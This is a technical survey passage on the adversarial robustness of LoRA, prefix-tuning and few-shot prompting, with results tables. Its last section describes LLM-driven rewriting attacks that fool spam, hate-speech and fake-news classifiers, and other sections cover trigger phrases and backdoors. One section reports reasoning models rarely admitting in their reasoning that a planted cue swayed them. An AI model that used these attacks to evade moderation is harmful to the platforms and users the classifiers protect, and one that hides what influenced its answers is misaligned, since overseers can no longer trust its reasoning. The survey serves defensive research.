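Training only a few parameters leaves little room to memorise the quirks of a small dataset, but it may also leave too little room to learn a robust solution. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) argues that the second effect matters more. Full fine-tuning can produce any model that a parameter-efficient method can, but not the other way round, and the paper concludes that this restriction makes parameter-efficient models easier to disturb. It reports supporting results on 15 datasets and 11 adversarial test sets. However, the theory describes only which models each method could produce, and with a few dozen examples, full fine-tuning may not find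 the more robust ones.

Cohen and colleagues cite evidence for the opposite view from a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More at Purdue University. By their account, More found that methods such as LoRA withstood both noise and adversarial changes better than full fine-tuning. They give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

*Decomposed Trust* found that fine-tuning often makes language models more sensitive to attack. It fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on mathematics or programming and measured how many points their accuracy fell from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. The loss grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, including all eight on SST-2, but shrank in five of the eight on QQP. The largest change was in the 7-billion-parameter base model, whose loss on SST-2 rose from 0.1 points to 34.5 after training on mathematics. Its initial loss was probably small because it was already poor at the task and had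 little accuracy to lose.

The two findings are compatible because More compared two ways of fine-tuning, while *Decomposed Trust* compared models before and after fine-tuning. LoRA could do less harm than full fine-tuning and still leave a model easier to fool than it was before. *Decomposed Trust* also found that low-rank compression often improved robustness, but this is little evidence about LoRA because compression removes parts of the pretrained weights, while LoRA keeps them all.

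The number of trainable parameters is probably not the only thing that affects robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compared seven ways of fine-tuning image models and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness. BitFit gave one of the better balances on simple tasks, while a method that changes the attention layers did better on harder ones. LoRA preserves the inherited backdoor triggers that Luong and Chen tested, but *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA resists several kinds of backdoors planted in the fine-tuning data better than full fine-tuning does.

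### Training on the worst nearby input

Cohen and colleagues tried to make parameter-efficient models more robust through adversarial training. Their method, SDBN ("Small Data Big Noise"), uses the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x+\delta \in S_x} L(x+\delta;\, \theta, y) \right]$$

Here θ is the set of trainable parameters, *L* is the loss and *S*ₓ is the set of permitted variations on the input *x*. The inner maximum finds the variation with the highest loss under the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to reduce that loss. Because words are discrete, SDBN adds the change **δ** to the word vectors.

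Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so SDBN uses a first-order approximation. If **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, then for small changes

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

If no component of **δ** may exceed ε in size, the best choice is to set each component to ε or −ε, whichever raises the loss, so **δ** = ε sign(**g**).

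A two-dimensional case shows the difference between this change and a random one. Suppose the input vector is (1, 0.5) and the model's score for the correct label is twice the first number minus the second, or 1.5. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)) = 0.201, and its gradient is (−0.365, 0.182). With ε = 0.1 there are four ways to move both numbers by the full amount:

| Change | Score | Loss |
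|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| (−0.1, +0.1), matching the gradient | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.4 | 0.220 |
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.6 | 0.184 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 1.8 | 0.153 |

The change that matches the gradient raises the loss by 0.062, close to the 0.055 that the approximation predicts. A change picked at random from the four raises it by only 0.004 on average, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

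In two dimensions, a change with random signs matches the signs of the gradient one time in four, but in 768 dimensions it almost never does. If all 768 components of the gradient are equally large, the matching change raises the loss by 768 units, while a random one typically moves it by √768, or about 28, in either direction. Random noise is therefore rarely close to the change that raises the loss most.

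SDBN trains normally for three epochs, then for 10 to 20 epochs on the shifted vectors. Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the shift, ε. With LoRA and 1,000 examples from Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, accuracy was 66.4% without adversarial training, 72.9% with ε = 0.0001, 63.0% with ε = 0.001 and 4.4% with ε = 0.01. Cohen and colleagues chose ε from these results and report the same 72.9% in their main comparison, so the gain on this dataset may be slightly inflated.

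### Misspellings and model-written variants

Small shifts in the word vectors cover some changes of wording, but not most misspellings. BERT-style models split unfamiliar words into pieces, so deleting one letter from "card" turns a single token into "c" and "rd", whose vectors are far from the original. A variant called SDBN-h picks a type of edit, such as deleting or doubling a letter, and lists every way to apply it once to the sentence. It then uses the gradient to estimate which result would raise the loss most, and trains on that one. This estimate is least reliable for such large changes in the vectors, so the chosen edit may not be the worst one, but it is a real misspelling.

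SDBN-p, the variant for text generation, uses GPT-5.2 to write five or ten noisy or reworded versions of each training example. These versions can differ too much from the original for the gradient to be useful, so SDBN-p runs the model on every version and trains on the one with the highest loss.

### Results with less and less data

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned models on Banking77 using adapters, BitFit and LoRA. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, swapping words in the test questions reduced accuracy by more than 50% in some cases.

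Much of this collapse is unrelated to noise. The next table gives BERT-base's accuracy with LoRA on unaltered Banking77 questions and the points gained by adding SDBN on three other datasets. TREC contains questions sorted by the type of answer they need, and 20 Newsgroups contains forum posts sorted by topic.

| Share of training data | Banking77, LoRA | Banking77, with SDBN | TREC gain | 20 Newsgroups gain | IMDb gain |
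|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 89.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 84.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 66.4 | 72.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 43.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

With 5% of the data, Banking77 has about 500 examples, or six or seven per class, and LoRA barely learned the task even on clean text. SDBN helps most in such cases. On IMDb, which has only two classes, LoRA still scored 84.6% with 5% of the data, and SDBN helped little at any data size.

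The choice of parameter-efficient method mattered more than adversarial training. With 5% of Banking77, an adapter without SDBN reached 58.7%, over 15 points more than LoRA with SDBN. SDBN raised the adapter to 63.7% and BitFit from 44.3% to 48.2%. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA. At a batch size of 32, 500 examples give only 200 to 400 training steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

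### Better learning or more robustness

Cohen and colleagues also compared SDBN's effect on parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning, using the encoder DeBERTa-v3 and a small part of Banking77. The table shows the points gained.

| Method | Clean text | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| BitFit | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
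| Adapter | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Reported gains suggest that adversarial training works better when few parameters can change, possibly because full fine-tuning can overfit the adversarial examples. But the gains are reported without the starting accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have improved less because it had already learned the task.

Every method gained more on clean text than on noisy text, so the number of points lost to noise grew. The simplest explanation is that SDBN helped the models learn to classify bank questions, which raised their accuracy on all kinds of text. Showing a gain in effective robustness would require comparing SDBN with ordinary LoRA trained on enough extra data to reach the same clean accuracy.

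The results for misspellings are better evidence of robustness because clean accuracy hardly changed. They come from BLESS, where the task is to name the relation between two words. The model was DeBERTa-v3, trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples.

| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| With random noise (NEFTune) | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
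| With SDBN | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| With SDBN-h | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

SDBN-h gained four to six points, while changing only the word vectors gained almost nothing. Random noise did about as well as gradient-aligned noise here, which suggests the direction of a small shift matters little when the test inputs are far outside its range. On Banking77, where the noise changed whole words, SDBN stayed ahead of NEFTune as edits rose from one to five per sentence. SDBN-h had an advantage on BLESS because it was trained on all three kinds of misspelling in the table.

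For text generation, models learned from 200 examples to answer questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) or tweets (TweetQA). The scores are exact match for SQuAD and F1 for TweetQA.

| Model and dataset | Noise | Clean, LoRA | Clean, SDBN-p | Noisy, LoRA | Noisy, SDBN-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SQuAD | Swapped words | 58.9 | 59.8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SQuAD | Sound-alike words | 58.9 | 59.8 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
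| LLaMA-3.2-1B, TweetQA | Cyrillic lookalike letters | 65.5 | 67.2 | 26.8 | 41.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TweetQA | Deleted words | 68.1 | 80.8 | 56.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD | Wrong keys | 58.0 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 69.0 |

The benefit varied widely. Qwen lost 3.8 points to typing errors instead of 10.6, but LLaMA-2 lost 16.7 points to deleted words instead of 12.0, although LLaMA-2 was more accurate overall. The gains may also come partly from the extra training text GPT-5.2 supplied, which the baselines did not have. Training a model on randomly chosen GPT-5.2 variants would show how much picking the worst one adds.

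SDBN also did better than ordinary LoRA and NEFTune when the test data differed from the training data. In one experiment, DeBERTa-v3-large was trained on 77 NLI pairs from fiction and tested on other genres. In another, the training data was 270 sentences of Egyptian Arabic and the test data came from other dialects. The method's overhead is fairly low. With LoRA, it increased the time per training step by 40% and left memory use almost unchanged.

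These tests used random typing errors and word swaps, not ones an attacker chose based on the model's answers. A model that is right on 90% of randomly misspelled texts could still fail on nearly all of them if an attacker chose the misspellings. Adversarial training helped Raman and colleagues' fully trained models against TextFooler but barely protected Wang and Lin's, so SDBN's gains may not carry over to attacks.

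### Attacks on prefix-tuned models

*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) compares a ten-position prefix with full fine-tuning of GPT-2 medium under adversarial attack. Yang and Liu trained on full datasets, so this is not a few-shot experiment. The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms, VIPER replaces characters with lookalikes, SCPN paraphrases the sentence, and TextBugger changes both words and characters. UAT puts the same three-token trigger phrase before every text of a class. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, in percent.

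| Training | No attack | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 24.8 | 4.6 | 30.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| Prefix | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Full, adversarial training | 93.6 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Prefix, adversarial training | 93.7 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 9.0 |
| Prefix, extra prefix at test time | 92.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 46.7 | 85.7 |
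| Prefix, both | 93.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 91.1 |

With the model frozen, the ordinary prefix was less robust than full fine-tuning to every attack except paraphrasing, where it led by 1.4 points. Adversarial training also helped the prefix less, with an average gain of about 9 points compared with 18 for full fine-tuning.

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with parameter-efficient methods gaining far more. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Cohen and colleagues' parameter-efficient models still had a lot to learn about the task, while both of Yang and Liu's models already scored over 92% on clean text, so almost all of the improvement had to come from resisting attacks. The prefix may have too few parameters for that. A prefix that Yang and Liu trained with a different adversarial loss, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities,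 still had zero accuracy after 15 epochs.

Adversarial training of the prefix was also very slow because each training step first took ten gradient steps to find a harmful change, whereas SDBN takes one.

| Dataset | Ordinary prefix-tuning | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| AG News | 8 hours | 93 hours |
| SNLI | 23 hours | 267 hours |

Training on texts altered by an actual attack took longer still, about 138 hours on SST-2 with PWWS. It raised accuracy under PWWS to 56.6%, but protection against other attacks weakened as training continued. Accuracy under VIPER fell from 42.1% after 20 epochs to 23.0% after 100, which suggests that the prefix was overfitting to PWWS.

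### A second prefix for each test batch

Yang and Liu's own defence leaves the trained prefix alone and adds another one when the model is in use:

1. They run the training examples through the model and keep those it classifies correctly. For each of the three lowest layers, they record the vector at the position where the model predicts the label.
2. They use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these vectors vary most. Together, the directions define a subspace of normal behaviour for that layer.
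3. For each batch of test texts, they take five or ten gradient steps on an extra prefix to bring the batch's vectors closer to these subspaces, then classify the texts with the two prefixes added together.

The extra prefix minimises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \left\| H^{(j)} \left( I - Q^{(j)} \right) \right\|_2$$

where *H*⁽ʲ⁾ contains the batch's vectors at layer *j* and *Q*⁽ʲ⁾ projects them onto the subspace. If the subspace were the horizontal axis of a plane, a vector (3, 2) would project to (3, 0), and training would try to shrink the remaining 2. This requires no labels for the test texts.

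On SST-2, the extra prefix raised accuracy from 16.6% to 50.4% under the PWWS attack and from 5.1% to 85.7% under trigger phrases, without reducing accuracy on clean text. It also increased the time needed to classify the whole test set from 0.3 minutes to 1.0. Preparing the subspaces took a minute for SST-2 but 12 hours for SNLI, which has far more training data.

The result for trigger phrases is impressive, but under the other four attacks the extra prefix brought accuracy only to between 45% and 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An attack that flips nearly every label pushes accuracy far below chance, so anything that disrupts the attack can bring accuracy back to about 50% without restoring much of the model's ability to identify the right label. Yang and Liu observe that, on texts altered by these attacks, the extra prefix makes the model's last layer spread its attention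 evenly, which would fit this explanation. On SNLI, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, accuracy under PWWS rose only from 25.5% to 34.7%.

The defence also works best on batches. When texts arrived one at a time, accuracy on SST-2 under trigger phrases was 73.1%. Subtracting the average vector of the training examples raised it to 87.9%, but lowered accuracy under VIPER from 44.0% to 40.3%.

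Yang and Liu tested their baselines against attacks that searched for weaknesses in the model, which is a much harder test than random noise. They seem to have tested their defence less severely, because the altered texts appear to come from attacks on the ordinary prefix. An attacker who knew about the extra prefix could include it in the search and look for wrong answers whose vectors stay inside the normal subspaces. The 85.7% should therefore not be taken as the accuracy under an adaptive attack.

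### Where altered prompts derail generated text

Unlike a classifier's answer, a generated summary can keep nearly all its wording but get a name, a number or the conclusion wrong. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a training method for LoRA. The method splits the summaries of a clean and an altered article into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments with similar meanings, and penalises the drift between them. Segments that drift most get extra weight in the loss.

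The method also penalises large LoRA updates in the attention layers. If an alteration changes a vector **h** by **e**, the output of a matrix *W*₀ + Δ*W* changes by

$$\mathbf{e}W_0 + \mathbf{e}\,\Delta W$$

The first term comes from the frozen weights, so fine-tuning can't affect it. The second comes from the LoRA update. A large update can amplify the disturbance, or reduce it if the two terms point in opposite directions.

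Li and colleagues compared their method with SMART, which trains the model to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Both methods used LoRA. The table shows how much the meaning of the summaries changed when the articles contained typing errors and deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. The change is one minus BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, so lower is better. The size of the update is calculated from its squared weights.

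| Model and dataset | Change in meaning, SMART | Change in meaning, new method | Update size, SMART | Update size, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 203 | 78 |
| BART-base, news (XSum) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 149 | 91 |
| T5-base, medicine | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1,001 | 774 |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 0.49 | 0.55 | 462 | 58 |

The updates became much smaller, but the summaries did not become consistently more stable. For Mistral, the update shrank to an eighth of its size, and the meaning of its summaries changed slightly more. Large updates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason altered prompts disrupt these models.

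The big improvement for T5 needs checking. With typing errors and deletions, only about 8% of the words in the new method's summaries changed, yet the summaries' overlap with the reference summaries fell by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have been validly reworded, but that is hard to believe when so few words changed.

The method did better on data the model had not been trained on. When BART was trained on news and then summarised medical articles, the change in meaning was 0.19 with this method and 0.33 with SMART. Paraphrasing did far more damage than synonyms in every setting, so tests that change only single words can make a model look more stable than it is.

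These scores cover whole summaries, so they don't measure whether the names, numbers and conclusions that motivated the method became more reliable. Li and colleagues also report no results for ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning, so their experiment compares ways of making LoRA more robust but can't show whether LoRA itself makes generated text more or less stable.

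## Adversarial inputs and shortcuts in few-shot prompting

In-context learning can fail because someone has altered the input text to fool the model, as can happen with a fine-tuned classifier, or because the examples in the prompt contain a misleading pattern. For example, if both negative film reviews in a prompt happen to mention the ticket price, the model may mislabel a positive review that mentions it.

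### Patterns planted in the examples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts that contained four labelled examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label, so a model that linked the trigger to the first label would get them wrong.

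The tests used GPT-2 and OPT models, which are old and small by current standards. The table gives the OPT models' percent accuracy, averaged over three datasets of film or product reviews and one of offensive posts.

| Model | No trigger | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.5 |
| OPT 2.7B | 82.7 | 77.3 | 51.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 86.8 | 77.4 | 57.3 |
| OPT 13B | 90.0 | 71.1 | 57.1 |

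Adding the trigger only to the examples, or only to the test texts, changed accuracy by less than five points in nearly every case. Most of the loss therefore came from having the trigger in both.

Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With the word trigger, the 13B model lost 19 points, while the three smaller models lost between 5 and 9, with no trend by size among them. With the sentence trigger, all four lost about 30 points, and the 13B model was still one of the two most accurate. The smaller GPT-2 model lost almost nothing to the word trigger on SST-2, but only because it was already guessing without the trigger.

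The trend reversed on a different task, extracting a director's name from a question about a film. A word trigger lowered the 1.3B model's score by 15.6 points and the 13B model's by 6.6. The safest conclusion is that a model must be able to learn from its examples before it can learn a shortcut from them.

In prompts with eight examples, a trigger planted in just one did more damage than a trigger planted in four. Adding more examples to the prompt generally reduced the damage, but choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not.

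### Newer models and models that reason before answering

A model that reasons before it answers could notice a planted pattern and reject it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three early reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In one test, the prompt began with easy multiple-choice questions that had a black square next to each correct answer. A harder question followed, with the square next to an option that could be wrong. In another, one example had a wrong label, and the model then had to answer that example's question itself. The prompt included a warning that some labels might be wrong.

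These were two of seven kinds of cue in the study, which also included a professor's opinion and an argument for one option. Across the cues, the reasoning models switched to the suggested answer about 10–30% of the time, although some models resisted particular cues better. Random variation and small changes to the prompt caused only 1–5% of answers to switch. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a misleading pattern.

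Reasoning training makes a model's use of shortcuts easier to detect. When the black square had changed an answer, QwQ acknowledged its influence 17% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 25% and Gemini 35%, compared with 3% for the best model without this training. When the mislabelled example had changed an answer, Gemini acknowledged it 49% of the time and the best model without this training 2%. Someone reading the reasoning for shortcuts would still miss most of them.

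Following the square isn't obviously a mistake, though, since the square marked the right answer in every example and in-context learning consists of finding such regularities. In one response, Gemini identified the correct option but chose the marked one on the assumption that the user wanted it. The mislabelled example is a clearer failure because the prompt had warned about wrong labels.

Worked examples can also mislead reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example shares many words with the question, reasoning models often copy its intermediate steps and sometimes its conclusion. In the paper's illustration, the example splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the question is about numbers divisible by 22 that are made from the same digits. The model concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions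 each add up to 18.

This illustration is weaker than it looks, because the copied conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. Divisibility by 11 also requires the difference to be a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but the four smallest digits add up to 10, so the difference must be 0. The model may still have reached the right intermediate result for a bad reason, which could lead to errors on other questions.

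### Training models to resist misleading cues

One remedy is consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered without reasoning first. During training, the only cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B". The test also included five cues not used in training, including wrong few-shot examples and planted squares.

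All four versions made the models follow the trained cue less. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of the cue's harmful influence and the other two removed about half. The models improved less on the five new cues, and one version barely changed how Llama responded to them. Training against a suggested answer therefore gives only limited protection against misleading examples.

The training also reduced the influence of cues that named the correct answer, about as much as it did for cues that named a wrong one. This follows from the method, because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every cue. If the same applies to few-shot examples, training a model to rely less on bad ones may also make it learn less from good ones.

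The position of the cue mattered too. Training always placed the cue before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of its influence. Gupta and colleagues then looked at a small group of attention heads that carry information from the cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The models had kept the mechanism for following cues, although it had less effect after training.

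### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

A company might fine-tune a model for a task and still want it to learn from new examples later, such as corrections from users. Fine-tuning on single inputs tends to weaken this ability. In *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that the obvious remedy, including examples in the training prompts, can make the problem worse depending on which examples are chosen.

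Their main experiment used machine translation. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil. With one general test set and one specialised set (such as medical or legal texts) for each language, this made 32 configurations. Each model trained with LoRA on 50,000 sentences, and the prompt for each sentence contained up to five translated examples. They compared three ways of choosing these:

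- Random examples usually have nothing to do with the sentence.
- Similar examples are the closest matches in the training data.
- The mixed method uses random examples for half of the training sentences and similar ones for a quarter. For the last quarter, it places one similar example among random ones. It also adds a paraphrase of the sentence, with the correct translation, to about a tenth of the prompts.

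Training with random examples taught the models to ignore the prompt. When the test prompt contained a close match, these models did worst in all 32 configurations, behind even models fine-tuned without any examples. Training with similar examples taught the models to rely on the prompt, and they did worse than models with any other kind of fine-tuning when it contained nothing relevant. Models trained with the mixed method were among the best at every level of similarity.

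Some models trained on similar examples copied an example's translation outright. When Qwen 2.5 7B was given a sentence to translate about adverse reactions in clinical trials, it output the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", which was one of the examples. When Llama 3.2 1B was given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group, it copied the translation of an example about a prison riot that shared only the word "Iraq" with the input.

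Malu and colleagues explain these results with a small mathematical model. Leaving out a term that averages all the example labels, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{f(x) + \sum_i e^{a s_i + b}\, y_i}{1 + \sum_i e^{a s_i + b}}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the answer the model has learned in its weights, *y*ᵢ is the label of example *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the example's similarity to the input. Training adjusts *a*, which controls how much similarity matters, and *b*, which controls how much the model trusts examples in general.

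Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = −5 and the model's own answer is 7. The prompt contains a nearly identical example with the label 10 (*s* = 1) and an unrelated one with the label 2 (*s* = 0). The first gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the second gets e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The model's own answer always has a weight of 1. The prediction is 9.98, almost exactly the label of the relevant example. If both examples are unrelated, the prediction is 6.99, almost exactly the model's own answer.

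Training with random examples lowers *b* until the model ignores all examples, while training with similar examples can raise *b* until the model uses every example, relevant or not. The model learns a high *a* and a low *b* only if training includes both relevant and irrelevant examples.

The experiments don't confirm the theory's suggestion that relevant and irrelevant examples have to appear in the same prompt. A simpler mixture, in which each prompt had either all random or all similar examples, did as well as the full method unless the test prompt contained a very close match. When Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from the full method, the two methods performed equally well, so the paraphrases account for the difference. These paraphrases resemble part of the test, in which the prompt contains a paraphrase of the test sentence along with its correct translation. High accuracy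 there shows that the model can find and reuse an answer, which is useful for user corrections but easier than learning from an example that is only related.

The variety of the training data also affects whether in-context learning extends to new kinds of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the limit was well below 120°, the models did well on functions like those in training but poorly on others. From about 120° upwards, they did well in every direction, including those not used in training. Adding noise to the labels raised the threshold to about 135°. Language involves much more than linear functions,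 so these angles don't apply to language models.

### Explanations for every label

Even with good examples in the prompt, a model can answer incorrectly if the test text is misleading. On HANS, for instance, a model has to recognize that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tried to make models examine the text more closely by having them explain how each possible label could be right before choosing one.

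An ordinary few-shot prompt contains a set *D* of labelled examples, and the model predicts the most probable label for the input *x*:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, D)$$

A 2024 method called X-ICL adds an explanation of the correct label to each example. The model then writes an explanation *r* for the new input and bases its answer on it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid r, x, D)$$

The weakness of this method is that the model commits itself to one line of reasoning, which may be the misleading one. Honda and Oka's version, X²-ICL, gives every example an explanation for each of the *L* labels, including the wrong ones. For a new input, the model writes all *L* explanations and then compares them:

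$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid r_1, \dots, r_L, x, D)$$

In the doctor and actor example, the argument for entailment might be that both sentences describe a payment between the same two people. The argument for contradiction would be that the actor paid in one sentence and the doctor paid in the other. The argument for neutral would be that the doctor might also have paid the actor at some other time. Writing out the last two arguments makes it harder to overlook who paid whom.

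The method needs little extra human work. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the eight examples in each prompt, and a person had to supply only one sample explanation per label.

Honda and Oka tested five models on eight datasets that differ adversarially from the few-shot examples: HANS, PAWS, the three rounds of ANLI and three other NLI challenge sets. They sampled up to 500 items from each and averaged the results over four random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on these eight sets, and on SNLI and QQP, which match the examples.

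| Model | Adversarial, ordinary prompt | Adversarial, one explanation | Adversarial, all labels explained | Matching, ordinary prompt | Matching, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
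| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

Explaining every label raised the average score on adversarial inputs by 2 to 7 points over ordinary few-shot prompts. The largest single gain was on HANS, where Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 73.1% to 85.4%. Explanations added less than a point for GPT-4o, which already scored 88.1% on HANS with an ordinary prompt. RoBERTa-large scored only 54.8% on HANS after fine-tuning on 512 examples per class.

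Four of the five models lost accuracy on data that matched the examples, and Phi-4 lost almost eight points. Honda and Oka suggest that copying the patterns in the examples works well when the test data share those patterns, so reasoning that departs from them lowers accuracy overall. A user would need some idea of how much the inputs will differ from the examples before choosing this method.

The PAWS results are hard to interpret. Explaining every label raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PAWS from 65.2% to 70.9% but lowered it on QQP from 83.7% to 78.9%, and Phi-4 showed the same pattern. This could happen if the explanations just made the models answer "not a paraphrase" more often. If the test used the Quora portion of PAWS, always giving that answer would score about 72%. The gains don't depend on PAWS, however, since they range from 1.5 to 6.4 points on the seven NLI sets alone.

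Much of the benefit of explaining every label comes from reasoning of any kind. On the three rounds of ANLI, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with an ordinary prompt and 70.9% when the examples explained every label. Keeping the ordinary examples and adding "Let's think step by step" gave 68.8%, about two thirds of the gain. Asking the model to consider every label without showing it how gave 68.5%, because GPT-4o often did not follow the instruction and reasoned in the usual way. The remaining two points seem to require examples that show how to compare the labels.

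Choosing better examples helped less than explaining them. Honda and Oka tested a method that searches up to 44,000 labelled examples for a varied set similar to the input. With this method, GPT-4o averaged 73.4% on the eight adversarial sets, about one percentage point higher than with an ordinary prompt.

Close reading can also cause errors. GPT-4o sometimes used outside knowledge, which the NLI task doesn't allow, and sometimes gave a reasonable answer that differed from the official label. For example, it inferred that a film was not in English because the film had been nominated for the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. The method also takes more compute, because the model must write several explanations for every input, and it works only with a short, fixed list of labels.

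All of these test sets are static and older than the models tested. The examples in the ANLI prompts came from ANLI's own training data, so they differed less from the test items than the examples used for HANS did. The results show that explanations help with difficult and unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show how well explanations would protect a deployed model from someone trying to fool it.

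### Texts rewritten by a language model

Language models make such attacks much stronger, because they can rewrite a whole message instead of swapping a few words. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both to write adversarial texts and to classify them. The classifiers had to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news zero-shot, from a task description with no examples.

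In the simpler version of the attack, one model rewrites a text and receives feedback after each attempt on whether the rewrite fooled the classifier and stayed close enough in meaning to the original. In the fuller version, separate model calls analyse the classifier's decision, plan the changes, write the new text and check its meaning. Both versions stop after a fixed number of rounds, and neither needs the classifier's probabilities or weights.

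The table shows the percentage of attacks that fooled the classifier, counting only attacks on texts it had labelled correctly. The same model wrote and classified the texts.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, simpler attack | GPT-4o, fuller attack | Llama-3-70B, simpler attack | Llama-3-70B, fuller attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 25.3 | 51.5 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Other spam | 44.1 | 47.4 | 75.4 | 61.3 |
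| Hate speech | 92.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| Fake news | 63.1 | 65.5 | 100 | 100 |

An earlier attack, in which a language model adds typing errors, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. So both classifiers had become good at ignoring small or random changes, but not changes another model had tailored to their decisions.

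The attacker doesn't need to use the same model as the target. When GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama-3-70B classified them, the fuller attack succeeded between 47.8% and 93.1% of the time, depending on the dataset. Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful texts on mostly smaller classifiers not used in the attack, and between 68.5% and 100% of the texts fooled these too. These transfer rates include only texts that had already fooled one model, so they don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

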